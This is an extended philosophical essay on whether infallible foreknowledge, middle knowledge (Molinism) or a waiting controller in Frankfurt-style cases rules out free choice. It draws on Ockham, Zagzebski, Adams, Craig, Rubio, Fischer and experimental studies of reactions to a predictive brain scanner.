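In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham rejected step 2 because some statements are about the past only in their wording. For example, the statement that Socrates sat for the last time an hour ago is partly about the hour since and the rest of his life, because it would be false if he sat down again. Philosophers now call this a soft fact about the past, and call a fact entirely about the past a hard fact. Ockham's followers say that the forecaster's belief is a soft fact, since it could not have existed unless Ana was going to answer.

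Philosophers have found it difficult to say exactly what makes a fact soft. In 1967 Marilyn Adams proposed that a fact about the past is soft if it entails something about the future. But the fact that Jack sat down yesterday entails that he won't sit down for the first time tomorrow, so it counts as soft, and so does every other fact about the past. Zagzebski adds that if one infallible knower in the past knows the whole future, and another in the future knows the whole past, then Ockham's reasoning leaves no hard past or hard future.

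Alvin Plantinga put the idea in terms of what a person has the power to do. Ana can let the telephone ring, and if she did, the forecaster would have believed something else yesterday. She wouldn't be changing the past, because there is only one past, and it contains whichever belief fits what she does. Having this power doesn't require her to cause the belief either.

But the forecaster's belief seems to be as much a part of the past as an explosion that happened last week. A written forecast makes this clearer. If Ana let the telephone ring, the ink on a note that has been in a drawer since yesterday would have to have had a different shape all along. Calling the arrangement of the ink a soft fact looks like a device for escaping the argument.

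A newer version of the reply gives a fuller reason why the belief might be an exception. The forecaster believes that Ana will answer *because* she will answer, not the other way around. Origen had already said this about God in the third century, and Trenton Merricks revived it in 2009. Philip Swenson and Andrew Law have since argued that the facts a person has to take as given are those that do not depend on what she does. Normally these include the whole past, but they argue that with an infallible forecaster, part of the past does depend on what she does.

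Todd had already challenged this kind of reply in 2013 with a case about punishment. Suppose that God, foreseeing what you will do tomorrow, punished you for it yesterday. The punishment depends on the act just as God's belief does. But you have already suffered it, and it is hard to believe that you could still avoid doing what you were punished for. In a similar case, a bank alarm sends its signal backwards in time, so the police are already on their way because the teller is about to press the button. Perhaps she could still decide not to press it if the alarm could malfunction, but an infallible forecaster doesn't malfunction.

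Swenson and Law don't share Todd's reaction, and they appeal to time travel stories in which the past seems less fixed. It isn't obvious how comparing reactions to such stories could settle the matter. But however one judges the punishment case, it gives no reason to think that the forecaster took an option away from Ana. At most, it shows that Ana has only one option in a world where the belief already exists, and that the belief exists because of what she does.

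### Whether the past is necessary

Zagzebski thinks that these replies all start too late, because the underlying problem has nothing to do with God, knowledge or freedom. She identifies three claims that cannot all be true:

- The past is necessary, and the future is contingent, in the same sense of necessity.
- Whatever follows from something necessary in this sense is itself necessary in this sense.
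- Some truths about the past entail truths about the future.

An infallible belief is not the only example of the third claim. Suppose there is a kind of matter that need not have existed but that, once it exists, cannot cease to exist before the end of time. Its existence yesterday is necessary, because yesterday is past. Its existence yesterday entails its existence tomorrow, so that is necessary too. But its existence tomorrow is also contingent, because tomorrow is in the future. This contradiction arises without any forecast or any threat to someone's freedom.

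Zagzebski argues that fatalists rely on a difference between past and future in step 2 and have abolished it by step 6. Fatalists could reply that they assume in step 2 only that the past is necessary, not that the future is contingent, so they can conclude without contradiction that the future is necessary too. Zagzebski grants that she has not shown fatalism to be false. She objects that the idea of a necessity special to the past gets its sense from the contrast with the future, so an argument that destroys this contrast can't keep relying on it.

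Zagzebski suggests that people who say there is no use crying over spilled milk mean something simpler, namely that nothing now can cause or prevent what has already happened. Suppose that this transfers from the past belief to Ana's answer, as necessity did in step 5. Nothing today can prevent or cause yesterday's belief, so nothing today can prevent Ana from answering or cause her to answer. The fatalist wants the first conclusion. The second implies that Ana herself can't cause her answer, which hardly anyone accepts and fatalists don't mention. Zagzebski asks why anyone should accept one half of the transfer and not the other.

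One possible answer draws on Carl Ginet's description of freedom as the freedom to add to the past as it is given. If the given past includes the forecaster's belief, Ana can add her answering the telephone to it, and be the cause of that, but she cannot add the telephone ringing unanswered. This would explain why only one half of the transfer holds. It also brings back Ockham's question of whether the belief is part of the given past, so Zagzebski's argument weakens step 2 considerably but does not quite refute it.

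Todd has a different explanation of why the argument seems to show that Ana is unfree. In 2022 he suggested that the obstacle to her freedom is most plausibly whatever causes had to be in place for anyone to foreknow her action. John Martin Fischer and Wasserman replied in 2025 that it is unclear why every limit on freedom has to be a cause. Todd's suggestion is still a good reason to choose examples carefully. A forecaster who calculates what Ana will do from the state of her brain can be infallible only if that state fully determines what she will do, and then determinism may threaten her freedom whether or not anybody does the calculation.

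### What people say about a perfect brain scanner

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris used an imaginary brain scanner to persuade readers that free will is an illusion. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) tested whether people react to such a machine as he expected. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* (Nahmias and Thompson) describes the scenario and reports figures from a study the two ran with Shepard and Reuter.

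A woman named Jill wears a lightweight cap for a month. It lets neuroscientists predict everything she will decide, with 100% accuracy, before she is aware of deciding. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they predict that too. They cannot alter anything in her brain. On election day they see that she is about to choose Green for governor, and she votes for Green.

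The participants were 147 students at Georgia State University, of whom 122 passed the checks on comprehension and attention. Among these, 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 90.2% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12.3% agreed that people would not have free will if the technology existed. Most did not dismiss the machine as a fantasy either, since 80% thought that it could exist one day. When the researchers asked for reasons, none of the doubters mentioned free will or the soul. In the pilot for an older experiment, about a supercomputer that predicts a bank robbery twenty years before the robber's birth, some people had rejected the story precisely because the robber must have free will, according to the survey *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*

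A second group of 166 people read a version in which the scientists could also change Jill's decisions without her noticing. When the scientists did so, 80.2% said she lacked free will. When the scientists could have done so but did not, 74.3% said she had it. That is about 17 percentage points lower than in the version where the scientists could only watch, so the unused power to interfere seems to have affected some people's judgments about her free will.

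In their other experiments, Nahmias and colleagues changed how the prediction worked. One emphasised that the mind depends entirely on the brain, and another replaced the scanner with mindreaders, a setup that suggests the mind is separate from the brain. The pattern of answers was similar in both. People seem to worry about manipulation, but not much about prediction or what minds are made of.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, repeated the first experiment online with the original wording and found an even sharper contrast. They analysed answers from 102 people. Of those who read about prediction, 94% said that Jill chose freely, while everyone who read about manipulation said that she did not. But among people who called the predicted vote free, 69% said that she could have voted differently after the brain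 activity occurred, and 84% said that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision. Rose and colleagues conclude that these people had not really accepted the story, but had read into it their own belief that choices are undetermined, and were calling an undetermined choice free.

This is a serious criticism, but it depends on a particular reading of "could". The predictions in the story are always right, but step 4 of the telephone argument requires that they could not be wrong, which is not part of the story. Someone can consistently think that Jill could have voted for another candidate, that she wasn't going to, and that the scientists knew it. The critics' reading is still a natural one, because in the story earlier brain activity would allow anyone to predict everything a person does.

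The result of a later experiment in the same series is harder to explain away. In the scenario, Jill presses a button with her left hand, as predicted. Participants rated their agreement that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the right hand. Average agreement was 5.23 out of 7, compared with 3.12 in the manipulation version. If such a person did use the right hand, the prediction would fail.

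Another result with the button counts against the critics. Of those who read about prediction, 97% said that Jill chose freely, but only 24% of them thought that she could have used her other hand after the brain activity occurred. Most of them called her choice free while denying that she had an alternative at that point. Yet 62% said that she could have changed her mind when she became aware of her decision, which happens later. These answers are hard to reconcile and suggest that many people have no settled view of what prediction rules out.

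*Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports that people mostly judge determinism incompatible with free will once an experiment makes them attend to two different senses of being able to do otherwise. That result concerns determinism, not prediction by itself. The finding that has held up best is that people respond differently to a scientist who watches than to one who manipulates. It shows that many people who call Jill free are judging by what the scientists do to her. The telephone argument could still be sound, since most people could be wrong about what follows from infallibility.

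### Knowing a future and selecting it

The telephone example can illustrate the same contrast. Suppose that two people each leave a note saying "Ana will answer". The first is the infallible forecaster, who writes it because Ana will answer. The second writes it because she likes the idea, and she has wired the telephone to an implant that will move Ana's arm if Ana hesitates. Both notes are right, so comparing them with events would reveal no difference. But the second writer has made it impossible for Ana to let the telephone ring, while the forecaster has left that to Ana's own choice.

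If the telephone argument succeeds, Ana has no alternative once the note exists, and a libertarian who accepts step 9 would have to call her unfree. But the forecaster still wouldn't have selected what she does. Her reasons for answering would be her own, and the forecaster would have no more power over her than a stranger who never thought about her.

The forecaster may not even be able to use what she knows to choose a future. She knows that Ana will answer, but that outcome already includes the effects of anything the forecaster does beforehand, so the knowledge comes too late to help her decide whether Ana answers. Open theists, who deny that God infallibly foreknows free choices, argue for this reason that simple foreknowledge would be useless for governing the world. Hunt disagrees and has described cases in which it would help. But to pick a history that includes Ana's free choices,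 a selector would need to know what Ana *would* do if the telephone rang at eight, if Ben were calling, or if it never rang. This is middle knowledge, and someone who had it before deciding what to create could use it to select a history.

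## A creator who compares all feasible worlds and makes one actual

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God used middle knowledge in deciding what to create. His followers, called Molinists, have worked out in unusual detail how a selector could survey the possible futures, choose one and leave the people in it free. They are libertarians about free will, but they also hold that God controls all of history without taking risks.

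### Molina's order

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge*, theologians before Molina recognised two kinds of divine knowledge. Natural knowledge consists of necessary truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and includes everything that is possible. Free knowledge concerns what actually happens, which depends on what God decides to create. Between them Molina added middle knowledge, which consists of the true counterfactuals of freedom, statements of what a particular person would freely do in particular circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise.

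On this view, the creator's knowledge and decision come in the following order:

1. The creator knows every necessary truth, and therefore every way the world could be.
2. It knows what each person it could create would freely do in any circumstances.
3. It decides whom to create and in what circumstances.
4. It knows everything that will happen, because this follows from its decision and what it knew at step 2.

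The steps are listed in order of explanation and need not take any time. The decision depends on what the creator knows at step 2, but there may never have been a moment when the creator had that knowledge and was still undecided.

Molinists have to say that the counterfactuals are contingent, meaning that they could have been false. If it were necessary that Ana would stay after receiving a certain letter, she would not stay freely. They also have to say that the creator does not make the counterfactuals true, because the creator would then be making Ana's decision follow from the letter. In *Modest Molinism*, Bergmann (2024) compares the counterfactuals to a hand of cards that nobody in particular dealt and that the creator can only play.

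Even so, knowing how people would choose gives the creator a lot of power. The philosopher Robert Adams (1991) remarks in *An Anti-Molinist Argument* that anyone who knew how every possible person would respond to every combination of incentives could probably become emperor of the world without being omnipotent.

### The letter

Suppose the creator can have a letter reach Ana or hold it back. If it comes, she will freely stay in town, and if it doesn't, she will freely leave. Ben will freely do the opposite of whatever Ana does. The letter, Ana and Ben can each go one of two ways, so there are eight combinations:

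| Letter | Ana | Ben | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes | Stays | Stays | No: Ben would leave if Ana stayed |
| Comes | Stays | Leaves | Yes |
| Comes | Leaves | Stays | No: Ana would stay if the letter came |
| Comes | Leaves | Leaves | No: Ana would stay if the letter came |
| Doesn't come | Stays | Stays | No: Ana would leave without the letter |
| Doesn't come | Stays | Leaves | No: Ana would leave without the letter |
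| Doesn't come | Leaves | Stays | Yes |
| Doesn't come | Leaves | Leaves | No: Ben would stay if Ana left |

Philosophers call a complete history of this kind a possible world. All eight are possible, because Ana is able to leave after reading the letter even though she wouldn't. Molinists call a possible world feasible if the creator could make it actual given the true counterfactuals, and only two of the eight are feasible. The creator must still choose between these two, so they are not yet a feasible set in the sense used in the earlier examples. Once the creator has sent or withheld the letter, that set contains one history.

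A creator who wanted both of them to stay could not achieve this with the letter. It might try other circumstances, such as a telephone call from an old friend. Molinists disagree about how much a creator could achieve by choosing circumstances. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez was confident that God could obtain almost any free action in this way. Alvin Plantinga argues that God may be unable to obtain the most desirable patterns of free action, and uses this to explain how a good God could allow evil.

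Other counterfactuals would have given the creator other worlds to choose from. Two are about what Ana would do, one if the letter is sent and one if it is withheld. Two more are about what Ben would do, one for each of Ana's possible actions. Each of the four could have gone either way, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets. Exactly two worlds are feasible on each set, because the creator can only send or withhold the letter. Middle knowledge doesn't give the creator more options. A creator without it could still do either, but would not know which history it was choosing.

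### Why Molinists think that Ana and Ben are free

Suppose the creator sends the letter. Molinists say that the creator *strongly* actualizes the letter's arrival by causing it, but only *weakly* actualizes Ana's staying, by putting her in circumstances in which she freely chooses to stay. The creator does nothing to her mind beyond letting her read the letter.

Ana could also have left. If she had, it would have been false that she would stay on receiving the letter, and the creator would have had a different pair of feasible worlds to choose from. Bergmann follows Thomas Flint, another Molinist, in concluding that Ana has power over the counterfactual as well as over her action. This would also give her a kind of influence over which worlds are feasible, since the world in which the letter comes and she stays is feasible only because she would stay if it came.

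This power covers only circumstances that actually arise. The creator also took into account that Ana would leave if the letter didn't come, but the letter does come, so she never gets a chance to confirm or refute that.

### What could make the counterfactuals true

Adams thinks all statements about what people would have done in circumstances that never arise are false, because he cannot see what could make them true. This is the grounding objection. A prediction can be true because it corresponds to a later event, but if the letter comes, no event corresponds to the claim that Ana would have left without it. A glass's structure and the laws of nature support the claim that it would have shattered if struck. Nothing similar can support the claim about Ana, because if the absence of a letter had made her leaving inevitable, she would not have left freely.

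In *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the Grounding Objection*, Craig (2001) replies that the objection relies on a theory of truth that its supporters haven't defended. A "truth-maker" is whatever a statement is true in virtue of. Craig lists statements that are true although no existing object seems to make them so, such as "Dinosaurs are extinct today" and "Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo". If these have no truth-makers, perhaps counterfactuals don't need any. Or perhaps facts can be truth-makers, in which case the fact that Ana would have left could make it true that she would have left. Craig calls such facts "counterfacts", and argues that anyone who asks for a further ground is implicitly denying libertarian freedom. Bergmann finds a similar view by Trenton Merricks plausible. On that view, the statement about Ana has no truth-maker but is still true *because* she would have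 left.

Craig's examples show that a statement can be true without any existing object to make it true, but they are less like Ana's case than he suggests. Dinosaurs once lived, and Napoleon fought at Waterloo, whereas the statement about Ana concerns a choice that nobody ever makes.

It may be more like a statement about a coin that nobody tosses. Rubio (2024) notes in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument* that philosophers commonly regard both "it would land heads" and "it would land tails" as false of a fair coin. Craig answers that if the circumstances are fully specified, Ana must either leave or not leave, and he asks what other alternative there could be. There is none, but this shows only that she would do one or the other. The coin would also land one way or the other, but it doesn't follow that there is a particular way it would land.

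Craig also points out that we often seem to know such counterfactuals and base our plans on them. Plantinga says he is surer that some of them could be true than that truths in general must have grounds of this kind. Ben, who knows Ana well, may be right to rely on what she would do, but he needs only the claim that she would *probably* leave. A creator who takes no risks needs more than a probability. The objection therefore leaves real doubt about whether there are any truths of the kind middle knowledge requires. It doesn't refute Molinism, because the objectors have not shown that every truth needs the kind of ground they ask for.

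### Whether the counterfactuals come before Ana's choice

Adams has another objection, which applies even if the counterfactuals are true. One thing is explanatorily prior to another if it comes before it in the order of explanation, whatever their order in time. His argument, with Ana as the example, goes as follows:

1. On the Molinist view, the truth of every true counterfactual of freedom about Ana is explanatorily prior to the creator's decision to create her.
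2. This decision is explanatorily prior to her existence.
3. Her existence is explanatorily prior to everything she chooses and does.
4. If A is explanatorily prior to B, and B to C, then A is explanatorily prior to C.
5. So, on the Molinist view, the truth of these counterfactuals is explanatorily prior to everything Ana chooses and does. (From 1 to 4.)
6. On the Molinist view, if Ana freely stays after reading the letter, it is true that she would stay if the letter came.
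7. This truth is strictly inconsistent with her leaving after reading the letter.
8. If she freely stays after reading the letter, no truth that is strictly inconsistent with her leaving is explanatorily prior to her choosing and acting as she does.
9. So, if Molinism is true, Ana does not freely stay. (From 5 to 8.)

Adams expects Molinists to attack step 8. They might say that it seems right only because a weaker claim is true, that a free choice must be explanatorily prior to any truth that rules out the alternative. Ana's staying and the counterfactual would then each be explanatorily prior to the other. Adams finds this circularity implausible, and asks how a person's action could help explain a truth that is prior even to God's decision to create that person. He also thinks step 8 is plausible without the weaker claim, because it expresses the ordinary libertarian belief that whatever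 explains a free choice must leave the alternative open.

Merricks (2011) argues in *Replies to Hasker and Zimmerman* that if Molinism is true, Ana does bring about the truth of the counterfactual, although God cannot. He relies on a principle he takes Molinism to imply: if the letter comes and Ana freely stays in those circumstances, it follows that she would stay if it came. Merricks was answering William Hasker, who had argued that Molinism leaves people with no power over the counterfactuals about them. His reply helps less against Adams, who adopted Hasker's general approach but wrote his argument so that it doesn't assume people lack this power. Ana can bring about the truth of the counterfactual and still be unfree if step 8 is right and that truth also helps explain her choice.

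### A graph of what explains what

Molinists have also complained that "explanatorily prior" is ambiguous. Craig described a case where John is going to a party because Mary is going, and Mary is going because John is. Step 4 would then imply that John is going because John is going, which is absurd.

Climenhaga and Rubio (2022), in *Molinism*, therefore rebuilt the argument using directed acyclic graphs, a tool that scientists and philosophers already use to represent causes. Points in the graph stand for facts, an arrow from one fact to another means that the one directly influences the other, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started. A fact is prior to another if a path leads from it to the other. The main path in the letter example is:

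true counterfactuals → middle knowledge → decision to create → the letter comes → Ana stays → Ben leaves

Necessary truths also influence the creator's decision, and that decision and middle knowledge together lead to the creator's knowledge of what will happen. The graph has no arrow from this knowledge to Ana, so it does not help explain what she does. One version of the graph adds an arrow directly from the counterfactuals to Ana's staying.

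A set of facts *fully explains* an action if it settles that the action happens. Climenhaga and Rubio give a sufficient condition for this. Every fact in the set must be prior to the action, the set must entail the action, and anything that lies behind the set must influence the action only through it. Their main argument, applied to Ana, is short:

1. If Molinism is true, some set of facts fully explains Ana's staying and everything she does that influences whether she stays.
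2. If a set of facts fully explains an action and everything the person does that influences it, the person does not act freely.
3. So, if Molinism is true, Ana does not freely stay.

They defend premise 1 by tracing what is prior to what. The creator's decision and the counterfactuals are both prior to everything Ana does. Together they entail that she stays, because the creator decides to send the letter and she would stay if it came. Something has to explain this necessary connection. Ana's staying can't explain the decision or the counterfactuals, since they are prior to it. So either they explain her staying, or something prior to them helps to explain both them and her staying. In the second case, adding that further thing to the decision and the counterfactuals gives a full explanation.

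Climenhaga and Rubio say that Craig's party could not happen as he describes it, but that each person could go because the other has promised to go if they do, which involves no loop. They also argue that we need a notion of explanation that covers more than causes. Suppose a friend bets a dollar that he can pick eight people at random, no two of whom were born on the same day of the week. He is bound to lose, because there are only seven days. A mathematical fact therefore helps explain why he loses the dollar, even though part of the explanation is causal.

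To support premise 2, they describe a man called Plum. Scientists press a button that makes him reason selfishly, which leads him to decide to kill somebody. He doesn't seem to act freely. But if Plum had secretly paid the scientists to press the button, he would seem responsible, because the payment was his own act and nothing fully explained it. On the Molinist view, Ana has no such act, because the counterfactuals and the creator's decision account for everything she does.

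A Molinist might reply that the counterfactual only describes what Ana would do and doesn't influence her. That would be a good reply if it concerned the truth that she *will* stay, which depends on her staying. The reply is harder to defend for the counterfactual, because the creator consulted it before deciding whether to create Ana, and it would have been true even if she had never existed.

Perhaps the best Molinist answer is to accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Suppose the counterfactuals are true because of facts about Ana's essence, meaning what makes her the individual she is. Then any full explanation of why she stays includes her own nature. Philosophers who think freedom depends more on the source of an action than on alternatives may find that sufficient.

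Climenhaga and Rubio object that these facts must be contingent, since otherwise the counterfactuals would be necessary. Ana did nothing to bring them about, so she seems merely lucky or unlucky to have the essence of somebody who would stay. Libertarians usually answer worries about luck by saying that a person's deliberation guides her choice but didn't have to lead to it. They can't give that answer here, because the facts about Ana's essence, together with her circumstances, already settle where her deliberation will lead.

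### How much control is too much

In 2009 Dean Zimmerman, another critic of Molinism, objected that middle knowledge could give the creator too much control. Bergmann replies by separating two complaints.

One of them concerns the means of control. Suppose the creator uses specks of dust from before the Big Bang instead of a letter. If it arranges them in one pattern, Ana will freely stay billions of years later, and in another, she will freely leave. Zimmerman argues that Molinists have to accept this as possible, since they deny that anything about Ana or her surroundings grounds the counterfactuals. Bergmann replies that they can consistently require the creator to work through things that affect a person's mental states, as the letter does but the dust doesn't. This requirement is sensible, but if nothing grounds the counterfactuals, it is hard to see why they would all conform to it.

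The other complaint, which Bergmann calls the Extreme Manipulation Objection, concerns the amount of control. The creator might be able to get any possible person to do anything open to them by choosing suitable circumstances. In the letter example, it can get Ana to do either of the two things she might do. Zimmerman is tempted to say that being free includes not being under somebody else's complete control, though he admits he doesn't see how to prove this.

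Bergmann gives four replies:

- Molinists don't have to grant that it is possible for everybody to be this controllable.
- Complete control over everything people *could* do is no worse for freedom than the control over what they *actually* do that Molinists have always accepted. In Luke's gospel, Jesus seems to know that a man will give up his donkey if the disciples tell him that the Lord needs it. Zimmerman agrees that this man is free only if a completely controllable person is. Bergmann thinks that both are.
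- The word "manipulation" suggests selfish motives and a lack of respect, which a perfect creator would not have.
- Open theists, including Zimmerman, should also expect a loving God to use its knowledge of people to guide them as far as it can.

Anyone who is confident that a completely controllable person isn't free can also use the comparison with the donkey's owner to conclude that the man in the story isn't free. The replies about respect and love concern whether the creator *wrongs* Ana, but she might be unfree even under a kind controller. Those replies also depend on the controller's perfect goodness and on a creator's special rights over its creatures, which few other selectors could claim. When open theists say that God guides people, they mean a kind of guidance that leaves Ana able to surprise God, which she cannot do on the Molinist view.

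### A creator with too little to choose from

Rubio (2024) raises the opposite worry, that the counterfactuals could leave the creator with hardly any control. Suppose Ana would stay whether or not the letter came. Ben would then leave in either case, and the creator could decide only whether there was a letter. In the example, Ana does the same thing either way on eight of the 16 possible sets of counterfactuals. The creator's control is limited to the letter on all eight, since Ben responds only to Ana.

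Rubio calls the extreme form of this situation providential collapse. He uses a type of argument that he calls the argument from unacceptable possibilities. If Molinism implies that something unacceptable could have happened, we should reject Molinism. In his simplest version, he assumes that for any person, action and circumstances, the creator knows in advance whether the person would perform the action in those circumstances. The circumstances could be merely that two and two make four. Either Ana would stay if two and two made four, or she would not. Two and two always make four, so whichever is true settles what Ana does if she exists. The creator could avoid that result only by not creating her.

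Molinists can reply that circumstances as thin as these don't belong in middle knowledge. This seems right in the letter example, because whether Ana would stay if two and two made four depends on whether the letter comes, which the creator has not yet decided. Flint requires complete circumstances, including everything anyone has done up to that point and is doing at the same time. Rubio argues that even under a version of this rule, an unlucky set of counterfactuals might leave the creator only worlds in which people do much the same things, though he concedes that he can't strictly prove it. Molinists could instead adopt a weaker logic for counterfactuals, but then the creator might have too few counterfactuals to plan with.

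This matters to Rubio because traditional theology holds that God doesn't depend on anything else for important attributes such as control over history. If Molinism is true, God's control depends on luck. That is a serious difficulty for Molinism as a theory of God, but less of a problem for the idea of free choice in a selected world, since a selector that isn't supposed to be independent in this way can be unlucky. It does show that a selector who controls every circumstance may have little control over what happens, if people would do the same things whatever the circumstances.

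### The dilemma for a selector that foresees

The arguments about explanation don't depend on the selector being divine. If any selector, human or otherwise, infallibly foresees what Ana will do and uses this to decide whether to send the letter, then what it foresees either depends on the choice she actually makes or is settled independently of that choice.

If the selector's knowledge depends on Ana's choice, it comes too late to guide the decision about the letter, as it did for the forecaster and the telephone. If it did guide that decision, the letter would help explain her choice, her choice would explain the knowledge, and the knowledge would help explain the letter. Climenhaga and Rubio also draw their graph for this kind of foreknowledge, where no fact prior to Ana's choice entails that choice. They conclude that foreknowledge is harmless unless it helps explain what the selector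 foreknows. The selector might still use it for other purposes, such as ordering bread for Ana after foreseeing that she will stay, as long as the order doesn't affect whether she stays.

If the selector's knowledge doesn't depend on her choice, it can guide the decision about the letter. But the truth it relies on is then prior to her choice, and that truth and the letter together entail that she stays. Libertarians who accept premise 2 must conclude that she isn't free. Molinists accept that the knowledge is prior to her choice but deny that this makes her unfree, so they disagree with Adams and with Climenhaga and Rubio about what may explain a free action.

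A selector can avoid the dilemma by giving up certainty:

| What the selector knows | Can this guide the decision about the letter? | What is prior to Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|
| She will stay, because she does stay | No | Nothing that entails it |
| She would stay if the letter came | Yes | The letter and a truth that together entail it |
| She would probably stay if the letter came | Yes, at some risk | Only a tendency |

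A selector that knows only what people would probably do can choose their circumstances but can't guarantee which history follows. The risk of getting a different history from the one it planned grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose it can predict each of the town's 33 residents with 90% reliability, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting exactly the history it planned is 0.9³³, or about 3%. It could still be fairly confident of a rougher outcome, such as most people doing what it expects.

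### Why a compatibilist worries less

Compatibilists reject step 8 of Adams's argument and premise 2 of Climenhaga and Rubio's. Adams notes that compatibilists can still agree with libertarians that a free choice must help to explain what the person does. Ana's choice does this in the letter example, because she reads the letter, thinks about the friends she would miss and decides to stay, and she would have left if she had decided to go. For a compatibilist, it doesn't matter much that the selector knew in advance how she would decide and sent the letter for that reason.

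Compatibilists also have less need for Molina's theory. If a determined action can be free, the creator could settle Ana's character as well as her circumstances. Climenhaga and Rubio ask why anyone should then prefer a theory with contingent counterfactuals that nobody controls. Kenneth Perszyk has suggested that a compatibilist might still want the counterfactuals to be independent of God, on the grounds that manipulation takes away freedom even though determinism does not. Such a compatibilist accepts that prior facts may settle what Ana does, but may object if somebody arranged all those facts to get that result. In a story by Alfred Mele, for example, a designer creates a person in order to have him perform a particular act decades later.

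## Controllers who make sure of one result

Mele's designer makes sure of an act by arranging its causes decades in advance. A controller could also make sure of an act by watching the person and stepping in only if she is about to decide against it. In both cases, the person can't avoid doing what the controller wants. But the controller who watches may never have to step in, and then the act has the same causes it would have had if nobody had been watching.

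Suppose Ben is about to have an operation and Ana has promised to stay in town and look after him. If she leaves, she can be blamed for breaking her promise.

### The controller who waits

According to the principle of alternative possibilities, people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done something else. Step 9 of the telephone argument is the same condition, applied to acting freely. Hardly any philosopher doubted the principle when Frankfurt (1969) attacked it in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces the principle through the debate.

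Frankfurt thought that the principle owed some of its appeal to cases of coercion. If somebody forces Ana onto the bus at gunpoint, the gun makes her leave and also prevents her from staying, so it is easy to assume that she has an excuse because she couldn't stay. To separate the two effects, he asked what happens when a person has already decided to do something and then receives a terrible threat ordering her to do exactly that. Ana might react in three ways:

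- She ignores the threat, as she would have done if she had decided to stay. It has no effect on her, and she is responsible for leaving.
- She panics, forgets her own decision and leaves out of fear. She may be responsible for having decided to go, but not for going.
- She would have given in to the threat, but she actually leaves for her original reasons. Frankfurt thinks that she is as responsible as if nobody had threatened her.

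One could object that even in the last case Ana could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants her to leave but would rather not reveal it. Black waits until she is about to make up her mind. If he sees that she will decide to stay, he will make her decide to leave, using hypnosis, a potion, direct interference with her brain or whatever else would work. Ana decides to leave for her own reasons, so Black does nothing.

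Frankfurt concludes that Ana is responsible even though she could not have done otherwise. Black's readiness to act doesn't help explain why she left, and without him she would have left for the same reasons. The conclusion would be the same if a machine or a natural force played Black's part.

He proposed a different principle: people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Because of the word "only", the principle is consistent with compatibilism. If determinism is true, Ana may have left both because she had to and because she really wanted to.

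Black allows two histories in the feasible set. In one, Ana leaves on her own, and in the other, she leaves after he intervenes. Her inclination determines which one happens, so she still has a thin kind of choice within the set. But in both histories she decides to leave and Ben loses his nurse.

### Whether Ana really has no alternative

Black needs some sign of what Ana is about to decide, and Frankfurt suggested a facial twitch. Suppose Ana's face has always twitched just before she decided to leave a place and never before she decided to stay. If Black sees no twitch, he intervenes.

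Lecture notes titled *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describe a common reply, known as the "flicker of freedom". On this reply, Ana had an alternative because she could have failed to give the sign. John Martin Fischer, who has defended Frankfurt's conclusion for decades, answers that such an alternative is too slight to make anyone responsible. This seems right when the sign is a twitch. If the only thing Ana could have done differently was not twitch, and she can't control her twitches, it is hard to see why this should affect whether she is to blame for leaving.

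Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet raised a more serious difficulty, known as the dilemma objection. Either the twitch guarantees the decision or it doesn't:

- If it does, something that happened before Ana's decision determined it. Libertarians deny that such a decision is free, so Frankfurt can't assume that she is responsible without assuming that they are wrong.
- If it doesn't, Ana could twitch and then decide to stay. Black would have seen the twitch and done nothing, so she could have done otherwise.

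Frankfurt had said in a footnote that the twitch need only be connected to what follows it, not determined by anything earlier. But a libertarian can then say that Ana chose freely before the twitch, when she still had alternatives. Ginet also pointed out that a controller who intervenes late leaves a person able to avoid making a decision at a particular moment. Even if Ana had to decide to leave by noon, she could have avoided deciding at five to twelve.

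In *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, Cohen describes a reply in which Fischer accepts determinism. Without assuming that Ana is responsible, Fischer argues only that if determinism takes away her responsibility, it does so for some reason other than taking away her alternatives. Black takes them away too, and his presence seems irrelevant to whether she is to blame. A libertarian can answer that determinism also produces her decision, whereas Black doesn't. That is a reasonable answer, but it bases the objection on the source of her decision rather than on her lack of alternatives.

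Other philosophers have tried to construct cases in which nothing determines the decision and the person still can't avoid it. In 1998 Mele and David Robb imagined a controller who needs no sign. He starts a process in the person's brain that will produce the decision at noon unless she makes the same decision by herself at noon, which she does. Derk Pereboom instead uses a sign that is necessary for the alternative but not sufficient for it. In a version with Ana, she could decide to stay only if she first thought seriously about Ben, though thinking about him wouldn't guarantee that she stayed. Black will intervene if she starts to think about him. She never does, though nothing determines that she won't. So she couldn't have kept her promise, even though she could have thought about Ben. A defender of the principle may reply that she is to blame for not thinking about him, since she could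 have.

*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad one. It holds that people who start from the commonsense view that responsibility requires alternatives have no good reason to give it up because of his stories. That may be true, but the stories support a more modest claim that even Kane, Widerker and Ginet can accept, which is that a controller who never acts does not excuse Ana. This is so on either side of their dilemma. If something already determines her decision, Black's presence makes her no less free, and if nothing does, she keeps her alternative.

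### Two kinds of control

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, thinks Ana retains *guidance control* when Black is watching. A driver has this kind of control over a car when she turns it right by signalling and steering. If she could also have steered it left, she has *regulative control*. The two normally go together. But suppose she is taking a lesson in a car with dual controls, and the instructor would have turned it right if she had tried to go any other way. She steers right by herself, and the instructor doesn't intervene. She has guided the car as fully as any other driver, but she couldn't have made it go anywhere else.

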